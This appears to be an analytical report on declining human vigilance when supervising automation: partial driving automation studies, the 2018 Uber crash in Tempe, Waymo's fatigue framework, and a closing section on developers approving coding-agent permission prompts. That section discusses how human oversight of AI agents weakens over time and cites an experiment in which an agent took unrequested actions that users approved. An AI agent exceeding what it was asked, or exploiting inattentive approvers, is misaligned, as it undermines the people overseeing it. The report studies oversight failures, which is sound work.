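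In both experiments, the practice drive contained a larger share of dangerous vehicles than the long drive. Some of the decline may therefore come from participants adjusting to the lower rate. False alarms fell in the follow-up, which fits this explanation, but stayed level in the 2018 experiment. The team also reported a loss of sensitivity in the follow-up, but measured it with A′, which a stricter criterion alone could have lowered.

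Another team, Mishler and Chen (2023), found much the same pattern in *Boring but demanding*. Drivers using partial automation responded more slowly and detected fewer hazards over time. Both their sensitivity and their response criterion changed.

These findings don't show that automation causes the decline, because people might decline just as much when they drive themselves. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) summarises a 2022 experiment in which Greenlee's team compared the two. Performance didn't change over time when participants drove manually. With partial automation, they raised more false alarms and became less able to tell dangerous vehicles from safe ones. This is the best evidence that the decline comes from supervising the car and not simply from spending a long time in a simulator. Growing reluctance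 to report hazards can't explain the decline, since false alarms rose.

### Four cars on real roads

In 2023 Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues looked for the same decline in vigilance on real roads instead of in a simulator (*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*). Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with partial automation on. They also did a detection task while driving, and the researchers compared their response times over eight consecutive periods.

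Performance on the task got worse over time, and the decline was steeper with the automation on. Performance also differed between vehicles, with the slowest responses in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences to the design of the displays and controls. They may be right, but the cars also differ in other ways, such as how they monitor the driver. The Cadillac tracks the driver's face and eyes with a camera, while the Tesla and the Volvo check for hands on the steering wheel.

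The detection task is a standard measure of a driver's spare attention. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation*, used a version of it in the same four models on interstate highways in Utah. A small motor taped to the driver's left arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded to each vibration by pressing a finger switch against the steering wheel. This gives about 270 measurements per driver in 18 minutes, far more than an experimenter could get from real hazards.

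A slow response on the task is hard to interpret, because the driver may be drowsy or may be giving the road their full attention. Strayer and colleagues say the task can't be used to tell these apart. Their drivers responded slightly more slowly with the automation on, which they interpreted as a sign that the drivers were paying more attention to the road. Brain recordings supported this interpretation, since alpha waves at the back of the head, which weaken when a person is visually engaged, were slightly weaker under automation. Biondi and colleagues, by contrast, interpret slowing over the course of a drive as a loss of vigilance.

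The researchers' interpretation of the gradual change is the more natural one, since few people study the road more and more closely as a motorway drive continues. But the response times alone can't prove it. They also can't separate the three causes of a decrement. Drivers are meant to respond to every vibration, so there are no normal events to reject and the researchers can't calculate a false alarm rate or a d′.

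### Why some studies found no decline

The Utah study is the most substantial contrary result. It included 71 drivers aged 21 to 64, some of whom drove more than one of the cars. Each drive lasted about 20 minutes. Strayer and colleagues found no meaningful difference in arousal or workload between manual driving and partial automation, and they argued that the study was large enough to detect one. The statistically significant differences explained at most 2.7 percent of the variation in any measure.

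This result is compatible with the steeper slowing that Biondi and colleagues found, because the Utah comparison averages response times over each drive. If response times rose steadily from 400 to 420 milliseconds over a manual drive and from 390 to 430 over an automated one, both drives would average 410 milliseconds, although the slowing would be twice as large under automation. The two studies used the same models and have authors in common, so they may share some data.

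The Utah drivers also had reasons to stay alert. They were new to the systems and said they felt more excited and nervous when using them. A researcher sat in the passenger seat throughout. Strayer and colleagues warned that people might behave differently alone or once the novelty had worn off.

A longer road study produced a similar average result. In *Human Factors Assessment of On-Road L2 Driving*, Biondi and Jajo had 30 people drive a Tesla Model 3 on an Ontario highway for about 40 minutes manually and 40 minutes with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. Automation didn't change their cognitive workload, as measured by how quickly they responded to vibrations on the arm. But with Autopilot on, drivers looked at the touchscreen more often and for longer at a time. Responding to a vibration doesn't require looking at the road, so a driver could respond promptly to every one and still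 miss a stopped lorry.

Brooks's Old Dominion University pilot is much weaker evidence against a decline. Its 20 minutes of driving were split into four short drives, and if the drivers paused between them, the pauses could have restored their attention. The total driving time was not necessarily too short to show a decline, since McWilliams and Ward (2021) note in *Underload on the Road* that most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes of a watch.

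The small sample is a bigger problem, with only nine people split between manual and automated driving. Suppose automation lowers detection by an average of 10 percentage points, and individual drivers' changes have a standard deviation of 15 points. With five drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend almost 19 points either side of the average, so a study could easily find no decline, or even an improvement. With 60 drivers, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. A pilot of nine is useful for checking that the equipment and task work, but it can't rule out even a large decline.

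Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator for ten minutes with the automation on and ten minutes with it off. The researchers tracked participants' eyes and later gave them a surprise memory test on the billboards they had passed. With the automation on, participants were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognise them afterwards, so some of their attention had moved from supervising the car to the scenery. They looked at billboards less towards the end of the automated drive, though they remembered them just as well. Ten minutes is too short to show much decline in vigilance, and remembering a billboard is a poor measure of whether someone would notice a hazard.

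### Is real driving a vigilance task at all?

A more basic objection is that laboratory results may not apply to ordinary driving, which lacks many features of the laboratory task. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) tested this in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*. They took the most cited vigilance paper or papers from each decade since the 1940s and listed 18 features of the situations in which vigilance declines, such as isolation, long duration, and rare signals among frequent irrelevant events. They then looked for these features in 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance.

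Some of the tasks used a signal and a response that both belong to normal driving, such as braking when the car in front slows down. These tasks had an average of 36 percent of the classic features, and the closest match had 12 of the 18. The other tasks, which typically added something artificial for the driver to respond to, averaged 64 percent. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that experiments on driving vigilance have little in common with the famous phenomenon the experimenters cite.

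That conclusion is a bit too strong. While 36 percent of the features were present, only about 18 percent were clearly absent, and the publications gave no information either way on the other 46 percent. Only about a fifth of the normal driving tasks came with any figure for how often signals occurred, so nobody could say whether the signals were rare. The review also predates the experiments on partial automation described here, and supervising a partly automated car is closer to Mackworth's task than ordinary driving is.

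Still, some experimental evidence supports the objection. In 2014 Szalma and colleagues gave people a vigilance task in which they moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and detection didn't decline. They argued that artificial displays cause much of the decrement. Detection did decline in the simulated drives of Greenlee and colleagues, which also moved people through a three-dimensional scene, so realism of this kind doesn't always prevent the decrement. But those drives were realistic only in some respects, since they took place on a straight, empty road with a stream of nearly identical parked cars.

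The on-road study by Biondi and colleagues is a better answer to the Delft researchers, because drivers' responses slowed in real cars in real traffic. But it measured responses to an added detection task, which the Delft researchers would not count as a normal driving task. They would say the same of the simulator experiments, where drivers reported hazards by pressing a button instead of braking. The road data therefore show that drivers can become less responsive even in real traffic, but not how many real hazards they would miss after half an hour. Researchers can't stage repeated emergencies on a public motorway to find out.

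Strayer and colleagues describe studies by Fridman and others that used cameras in privately owned cars. Drivers used partial automation for about 35 percent of their driving and continued to monitor the road while using it. In recordings from a 2021 study that Eddine and colleagues cite, however, drivers looked at the road 76 percent of the time when driving manually and 64 percent with automation. But people choose when to switch the system on, and they probably do so on easier roads, where they might look around more anyway.

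The 20-minute figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for a demanding monitoring task, but much less certain for an ordinary commute. A driver on a quiet motorway faces fewer events per minute, which should make monitoring easier, but also has much less practice at spotting the car's mistakes.

### Changes over weeks and months

Most people who use partial automation use it repeatedly, and their habits can change over much longer periods than a single trip. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The cars had adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. After a training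 session, participants drove wherever they liked and used the systems as much as they wanted.

Cameras recorded the drivers throughout. Analysts then coded when drivers had both hands off the steering wheel and when they were doing something else that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the touchscreen, eating or grooming. The analysis included only driving at more than 25 miles per hour on motorways and similar roads, and compared the first two weeks with the last two.

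In an earlier study of ten drivers (Reagan et al., 2021), drivers were more likely to be disengaged when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but only in the last two weeks of the study. Much of the increase came from drivers taking both hands off the wheel. The researchers suggested that drivers were becoming complacent as they grew comfortable with the system.

The 29 drivers in the 2024 analysis fell into three groups because Volvo had updated the software twice during data collection. In the first two groups, of ten people each, the odds of distraction or hands-free driving with Pilot Assist were higher in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group, of nine people, had high levels of these behaviors throughout.

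Several things could explain the third group's results. The researchers trained the first two groups largely with material that stressed the system's limits, whereas the third group heard more about its benefits and watched a researcher use it first. The third group also drove with both software updates, which made the steering assistance less likely to cut out and added more urgent warnings to hold the wheel. Its members may also have been more inclined to use their phones in general. They held a phone for 9 percent of the recorded time, including manual driving, compared with 1.9 and 0.8 percent in the other groups. The groups had only nine or ten people each, too few for any analysis to settle which explanation is right.

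Hands-free driving took up less than 1 percent of recorded time in every group. Activities that needed the eyes and hands were more common, at 13.4, 11.8 and 22.6 percent. A rare behaviour can stay rare even after a large increase in its odds, so using a touchscreen or phone and eating probably took far more of these drivers' attention than hands-free driving did.

Other long-term studies have found similar results. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, researchers at the University of Utah tested drivers before and after six to eight weeks with a partly automated car. Afterward, drivers paid significantly less attention to driving on undemanding roads. This supports the group's 2020 warning that its first-time users might not stay alert.

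Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute proposed in 2019 that drivers go through three phases. In the first, they experiment with the system and watch it closely, and by the last they rely on it too much and watch it too little. In the recordings behind this proposal, people who borrowed a car for a month stayed vigilant when using the automation, while people who drove their own cars were more likely to do something distracting. But the owners had chosen their cars, so they may have differed from the borrowers before the study began. Most of the cars also had only Level 1 features.

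### Why a change over weeks isn't a vigilance decrement

These field studies compare drivers' behavior across weeks, but a vigilance decrement develops within a single session. A driver who eats breakfast at the wheel in week four may be doing so three minutes into the trip, before any decrement could develop. The studies also record where drivers put their eyes and hands, not how many hazards they miss. Those behaviors affect what drivers can notice but don't measure what they do notice, because a driver can miss a hazard while looking straight at it or glance at the radio and still see brake lights in time.

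If drivers took longer trips in the last two weeks, a decline in vigilance within each trip could make those weeks look worse even if nobody's habits had changed. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare early and late minutes of similar trips in both the first week and the fourth. The decline within trips would appear as a difference between minutes 5 and 35 in either week, and a change of habit as a difference between the weeks at minute 5.

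The Volvo drivers plausibly became complacent, but to be sure, researchers would need to know how often Pilot Assist made mistakes on those roads and how quickly the drivers had to respond. A driver who glances away only on straight, dry stretches, having learned that the car holds its lane well there, may have adapted sensibly. But if a driver has seen no mistakes in four weeks and now reads messages in heavy traffic, that driver has probably become complacent, because four weeks is far too short to learn how often a rare, serious failure occurs.

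## What has happened to professional safety drivers?

A professional safety driver was at the wheel of an Uber test car when it killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Safety drivers ought to be better at supervising a car than the people who borrowed a Volvo for a month, because they are paid to watch the car, train for weeks and are often filmed at work. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the fullest account of the crash. The NTSB's investigators had the car's sensor logs, video of the safety driver and records from her phone.

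### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, at night, on a dry road with street lights. The system did all the driving, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

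Vasquez had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes. The system had disengaged, and she had switched it back on about 19 minutes before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives normally | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
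| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside its path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle fully in its path and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
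| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The car detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was outside a crosswalk.

When the system finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the system sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and it didn't want the car to brake hard for them. The safety driver was supposed to handle real emergencies, but the car made no sound when the delay began. The car still didn't brake hard after the delay, because the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to reduce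 the impact.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off to prevent conflicting brake commands and interference between the two sets of radar. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

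With these protections gone, Vasquez had to notice Herzberg unprompted. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure allows for a bend in the road, since drivers don't usually look far outside their lane while following a curve. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact and was steering by the time the car hit Herzberg. That is a fairly normal reaction time, so the main problem was that she had been looking away from the road.

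### Why the crash isn't clean evidence of a decrement

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent nearly 11 of them (34 percent) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds.

Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no such activity. The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, so the NTSB used the direction of her gaze, the streaming records and earlier video of her putting a phone there to infer that she was watching the phone.

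The crash came 19 minutes after she had switched the system back on. That is close to the 20-minute figure from the simulators, but probably by coincidence. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph covers more than 500 metres. It came about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road during the first lap, when she had been on public roads for only about 15 minutes.

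The stream also started at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the monotony of that drive can't explain why she turned it on, although she may have expected to be bored. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, but it relied mainly on interviews, phone records and witness accounts. These could show that she had time to sleep, but not how engaged she felt after half an hour of watching a car drive itself.

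Even without the phone, one missed hazard wouldn't show that her vigilance had declined, and the report describes no similar hazards earlier in the drive to compare it with. The NTSB also doesn't say how often she looked down in other three-minute periods, so the 23 looks don't show that her attention was getting worse.

The evidence for complacency is better. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She can't have had good reason to trust the system that much. Even if all 73 trips had passed without a serious failure, the failure rate could have been as high as one trip in 25, at 95 percent confidence. Uber had also trained her to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and she and other operators said they routinely encountered them.

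She still responded when the system warned her, about 19 minutes before the crash, that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. Someone who has learned that the car usually asks for help may easily stop looking for failures that come without a warning, but it is a guess that this happened to her. The report includes no analysis of her gaze on the 73 earlier trips, so it does not show whether she grew careless as the system proved reliable or had watched her phone from the start.

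### An operator nobody was watching

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them and recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It said that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person to do both, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road.

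The tablet made recording easier, but the remaining operator now had to do some of it while watching the road. The NTSB also pointed out that a second person can spot hazards and remind the first of their responsibilities. Vasquez probably would not have streamed a show for 39 minutes with a colleague in the next seat, although two people can also distract each other.

Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but no system that checked in real time where the driver was looking. Managers could review the video afterwards but rarely did, usually only when someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. Because managers reviewed so little video, 18 is a minimum. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's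 recordings. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's break rules wouldn't have prevented a decline in vigilance either. The company required operators to take a break after at most 4.5 hours of continuous driving and recommended one every 2.5 hours. In laboratory studies, much of the decline occurs within the first half hour.

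### Who was responsible?

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate means to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, so "probable cause" doesn't mean it found Vasquez more at fault than Uber.

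In March 2019, the county attorney handling the case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

There is a reasonable case for holding her responsible. She knew the rule against using a phone, she broke it throughout the drive, and a watchful driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her phone use also differed greatly from the involuntary lapses in laboratory studies, where people miss signals they are trying to detect.

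Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He criticised Vasquez for using her phone, but he thought Uber had become complacent too, because it had removed the second person from the car when things were going well and had not checked whether operators followed its ban on phone use.

Uber couldn't have known which operator would lapse, or when, but it could have expected some of them to. It employed 254 operators in Tempe. If each of them watched a show on one shift in 200, a hypothetical rate, then on a day when all 254 worked, more than one would do so on average. An employer that relies on every operator to watch the road on every shift should therefore expect lapses fairly often, even if nearly all of them are conscientious.

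This doesn't excuse Vasquez, but Uber's failures matter more than hers for preventing the next crash. Punishing her didn't change the job for the other 253 people who had it, and only Uber could change it.

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require safety reports from companies testing automated vehicles on public roads and to check whether their plans included adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to make companies explain, in an application, how they would manage inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before the state issued a permit. It asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. The NTSB issued the recommendations in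 December 2019 and requested replies within 90 days, but it could not force anyone to adopt them (NTSB, 2019).

By then, Uber had already put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and tested at no more than 25 mph. These changes don't depend on a single theory of why Vasquez looked down, which is sensible because so little is known about that. With so many changes, though, it is impossible to tell which helped most. Uber agreed to sell the division in December 2020, long before the safety management system was due to be complete.

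### What Google saw in 2012 and 2013

Google had seen similar behaviour years before the Tempe crash. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) describes trials from 2012 and 2013, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project. Employees who had not worked on the system used it on freeways, where it controlled the car within its lane. They had two hours of training, which covered the system's limits, and knew cameras were recording them.

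The recordings showed people using personal devices extensively and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some had microsleeps, and a few slept at the wheel for longer. By the end of the programme, every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point.

Incautious behaviour occurred in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, but in only 11 percent of those under 15 minutes. This may be an effect of time on task, but a longer session also gives a person more chances to do something careless. If the risk per minute were constant, a session four times as long as a short one would include incautious behaviour about 37 percent of the time. To reach 66 percent, the long sessions would have to be about nine times as long as the short ones, or more than an hour and a half if the short ones averaged ten minutes.

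So the longer sessions probably did get worse, unless they were very long. They may also have differed in other ways, such as by taking place late in the day or on emptier roads. Favaro and colleagues don't say how many people took part or how many sessions they recorded, and they count incautious behaviour, not missed hazards. The effects appeared within two weeks of use, which suggests habits were also changing between sessions. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that people stop watching than of exactly when or why they stop.

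Google gave up on a system that needed its customers to watch the road and decided to build one that could handle the whole driving task without human help, partly because of what the recordings had shown. Waymo has a commercial interest in this account, since it sells driverless rides and competes with companies that sell partial automation. But the decision is consistent with the evidence, and it meant that passengers no longer had to supervise the car. Waymo's own staff still had to sit in test cars and supervise a system that became duller to watch as it improved.

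### Waymo's fatigue framework

In 2022, Favaro and colleagues described 20 countermeasures in Waymo's framework for managing driver fatigue. These prevent fatigue, monitor for it and reduce its effects before, during and after a drive. Transportation companies employ Waymo's safety drivers, whom Waymo calls autonomous specialists, so much of the framework consists of recommendations to those companies. Waymo, which designs the job, thus shares responsibility for tired drivers with the companies that schedule their shifts.

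Prevention begins with training on the causes and signs of fatigue. New specialists first work with a second person in the car and must pass an assessment before working alone. If an employer has to change someone's shifts, it should move them later, because moving them earlier disrupts sleep more. For example, the start time might move two hours later on each of two successive days.

When specialists start or resume supervising, they rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Anyone who reports a 6 or higher, meaning at least some signs of sleepiness, should consider a break and then fill in the survey again. Employers are not supposed to use the ratings to judge performance, because that would give people a reason to claim they were wide awake.

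Once the car is moving, a camera tracks the specialist's eyes and head. If it detects fatigue or distraction, it can trigger a tone, a flashing light and a vibration under the seat. It can also send live video to trained raters, who independently judge drowsiness on a five-level scale. Someone who is "slightly drowsy" may have longer glances and slower blinks, while someone who is "extremely drowsy" may close their eyes for more than four seconds at a time.

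The raters also check drivers whom the camera has not flagged, and they can't tell which videos were flagged, so they don't see drowsiness just because the software detected it. If one rater gives a high score during a routine check, a supervisor should act at once while other raters review the video. Depending on the severity, the supervisor can suggest a break, or someone can retrieve the driver and the car.

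Favaro and colleagues decided that monitoring alone wasn't enough, so the framework also gives specialists something to do. Specialists can comment on the drive or label what they see whenever they like. If they haven't interacted with the car for a certain time or distance, the system gives them a cognitive task. The task might be a spoken question about the current driving conditions, which the specialist answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

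The system can vary the timing of its questions so that experienced specialists don't learn to expect them. Specialists may ignore a question whenever safety requires, but if they miss one, the system can ask again, and a second miss can prompt a call from support staff, a video check or an alert. If the responses suggest severe fatigue, support staff can have the car pull over. The system can also adjust how often it asks, based on each specialist's record. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks improved alertness only briefly in earlier research, which is why the system repeats them.

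Another alert covers handovers that the specialist doesn't notice. If the car hits a pothole and the specialist's foot taps the accelerator, the system may treat the tap as a request for manual control. It then hands over the car with a first alert, which a drowsy person could miss, leaving nobody driving. If the specialist does nothing after the handover, the car gives a secondary alert, and if that fails too, it can notify support staff. The system can hold back the secondary alert in an emergency, when another noise might distract someone who is already trying to avoid a crash.

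After a fatigue episode, the employer can give the specialist a break, assign them work away from the road, change their schedule or retrain them. If the problem continues, the specialist may lose permission to supervise cars.

The framework doesn't treat a second person in the car as a sufficient safeguard. A colleague in the passenger seat faces forwards, can't see the driver's eyes clearly and may get tired too. In Waymo's interviews, specialists were reluctant to report colleagues they felt close to, and took pride in not appearing tired. Some also assumed they were fine unless the other person spoke up.

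Waymo's evidence shows that a second person is poor at detecting a driver's fatigue, but not that one operator is as safe as two. A second operator who can't judge how drowsy the driver is can still notice a pedestrian, or a television show playing on the driver's phone. Waymo's evidence is therefore consistent with the NTSB's approval of Uber's return to two operators.

### No results to judge it by

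Favaro and colleagues give no outcome data for the framework. They don't report how often specialists became drowsy before and after Waymo introduced it, how many cognitive tasks specialists missed, or whether specialists noticed more of the car's mistakes. They also don't compare teams that used different countermeasures. They say Waymo's experience supports the framework, but that many of the methods need more research in people who supervise advanced automation.

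Some of the missing evidence should be easy to collect. If specialists answer prompts during a long shift, Waymo could compare their response times in the first ten minutes with those two hours later. These times would not show how well specialists spot hazards, because a car may fail without alerting them. To measure that, Waymo could check what share of the car's mistakes specialists noticed in time.

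The framework also deals mostly with involuntary fatigue, whereas in the Tempe crash the operator, Vasquez, had chosen to watch her phone. Waymo recommends banning personal devices in the car, and its raters can flag them, so its system might well have caught her. But it would have done so through the kind of supervision Uber neglected, rather than by reducing her fatigue.

### Monitors outside the driver's seat

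Tesla has since moved the human supervisor out of the driver's seat. When it opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat, which has no steering wheel or pedals. In January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee in the car, while staff followed in another vehicle. Remote staff also support its cars.

These positions change what a monitor can do about a failure. Someone in the passenger seat sees almost the same road as a safety driver but can't swerve at the last moment, so they need to notice trouble earlier. A person in a following car may see the robotaxi drift out of its lane, but the robotaxi can block their view of a pedestrian in front of it. If they are also driving, watching their own road may keep them alert but takes attention away from the robotaxi. Remote staff depend on cameras and a network connection,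 which unavoidably adds some delay.

A company that removes the employee from the car may trust its software more, or it may have somebody doing the same job remotely, from a worse position. The removal therefore doesn't prove that the car no longer needs supervision. To know which explanation is right, an outsider would have to know how often the remote monitors intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

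### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports show what the cars hit and how badly people were hurt, but they are a poor measure of the monitors' attention. A car's mistake usually becomes a crash only if the monitor misses it or reacts too late, so the crash count depends on both how often the car makes mistakes and how often the monitor fails to correct them in time.

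Two companies' cars can crash equally often even if one company's monitors are five times as likely to miss a mistake. Suppose the first company's cars make a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its monitors miss 10 percent of these mistakes, while the second company's cars make one every 50,000 miles and its monitors miss half. If every missed mistake leads to a crash, both companies have one crash per 100,000 miles. Better software could therefore reduce crashes even as its supervisors became less attentive.

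Many crashes have little to do with the safety driver. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with test cars in autonomous mode, not counting the one in Tempe. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. An attentive safety driver can do little to avoid being rear-ended at a red light, but might prevent a crash that starts when the automation brakes for no reason.

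Injuries to test drivers, including those reported at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, are hard to interpret as evidence about vigilance because a safety driver can be watching the road and still get hurt when another car hits theirs. The severity of an injury depends on speed, the angle of impact and luck, so it doesn't indicate where the driver was looking. The injuries still matter as a risk of the job.

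In another of Uber's incidents, the operator saw an oncoming vehicle enter the test car's lane, took control and steered into a parked car. The incident counts as a crash even though the operator was clearly paying attention. Vasquez looked away for 26.5 seconds on her first lap, but this doesn't appear in any crash count because nobody was crossing the road at the time.

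## Do developers check coding agents less carefully over time?

Developers probably do check coding agents less carefully over time, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for drivers. In one company's experiment, people blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more approval prompts. Most of the other evidence comes from usage records and developers' own accounts, and it is often unclear from these whether a change took an hour or six months.

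Usage records, like crash counts, can miss lapses of attention that cause no harm. The log records the same click whether a developer read a command before approving it or approved it while looking at another window. If the command was harmless, nobody has a reason to find out which happened.

### Is a 93 percent approval rate a sign of inattention?

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent.

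Neither number measures how closely developers checked the requests. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. One developer refuses nine dangerous requests and 60 harmless ones they didn't want. Another refuses one dangerous request and 68 harmless ones. Both approve 93 percent, although the first catches nine times as many dangerous requests. A developer who refused all 10 dangerous requests and nothing else would approve 99 percent.

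Dangerous requests are probably rare. To test an automatic reviewer on real cases, Anthropic collected 52 actions from its own employees' sessions. It said the set was small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it.

The difference between 93 and 97 percent isn't evidence of declining care either. The agent may have made fewer objectionable requests as the underlying models improved. The users also changed, and the company doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

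Anthropic makes a better argument by comparing permission requests with plans. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they do object when they have something to consider. Still, a developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and few people have strong preferences about routine actions such as listing files. Part of the gap therefore exists because plans contain more to disagree with.

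To find out whether people read the prompts, somebody has to plant a request that an attentive reader would refuse.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would approve a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor hired them for what they knew only as a coding study, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed the dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

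Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. About 17 percent blocked it early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. As in the driving simulators, the researchers knew which event was the hazard, so they could count misses, which can't be done from usage records.

Unlike the drivers, each tester met only one hazard, so the researchers never measured the same person twice. They compared testers who saw the dangerous command early with others who saw it late. The comparison is fair if they chose the command's position at random, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. If they didn't, the late group may have contained more people who answer prompts quickly, and those people might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

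The company doesn't give the size of the groups either, but if the blocking rate was between 5 and 17 percent throughout, the late group can have had at most about 300 testers. A larger group would have brought the overall rate below 13.6 percent. With 300 testers, about 15 would have blocked the command, and the true rate would probably lie between 3 and 8 percent, which is a clear decline. With only 40, two would have blocked it, and the true rate could be almost as high as the early one.

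Even if the decline is real, it explains little of the testers' poor performance. If they had all done as well as the early group, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 percent. Drivers in the simulators detected 80 to 90 percent of hazards at first, so their detection rate could fall much further than that of the testers, who missed five out of six almost from the start.

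They may have been unusually careless because their own files were not at risk, and some may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer working on a production database might read more closely, or might be in more of a hurry and read less closely.

But people also approve actions they shouldn't in much shorter sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as spending money and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set general rules in advance and then saw an average of about 11 prompts. In that group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, and participants had individually approved 133 of them. Eleven prompts are too few to cause the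 kind of decline in vigilance that Anthropic reports after 50, so the participants may have misjudged what they were approving.

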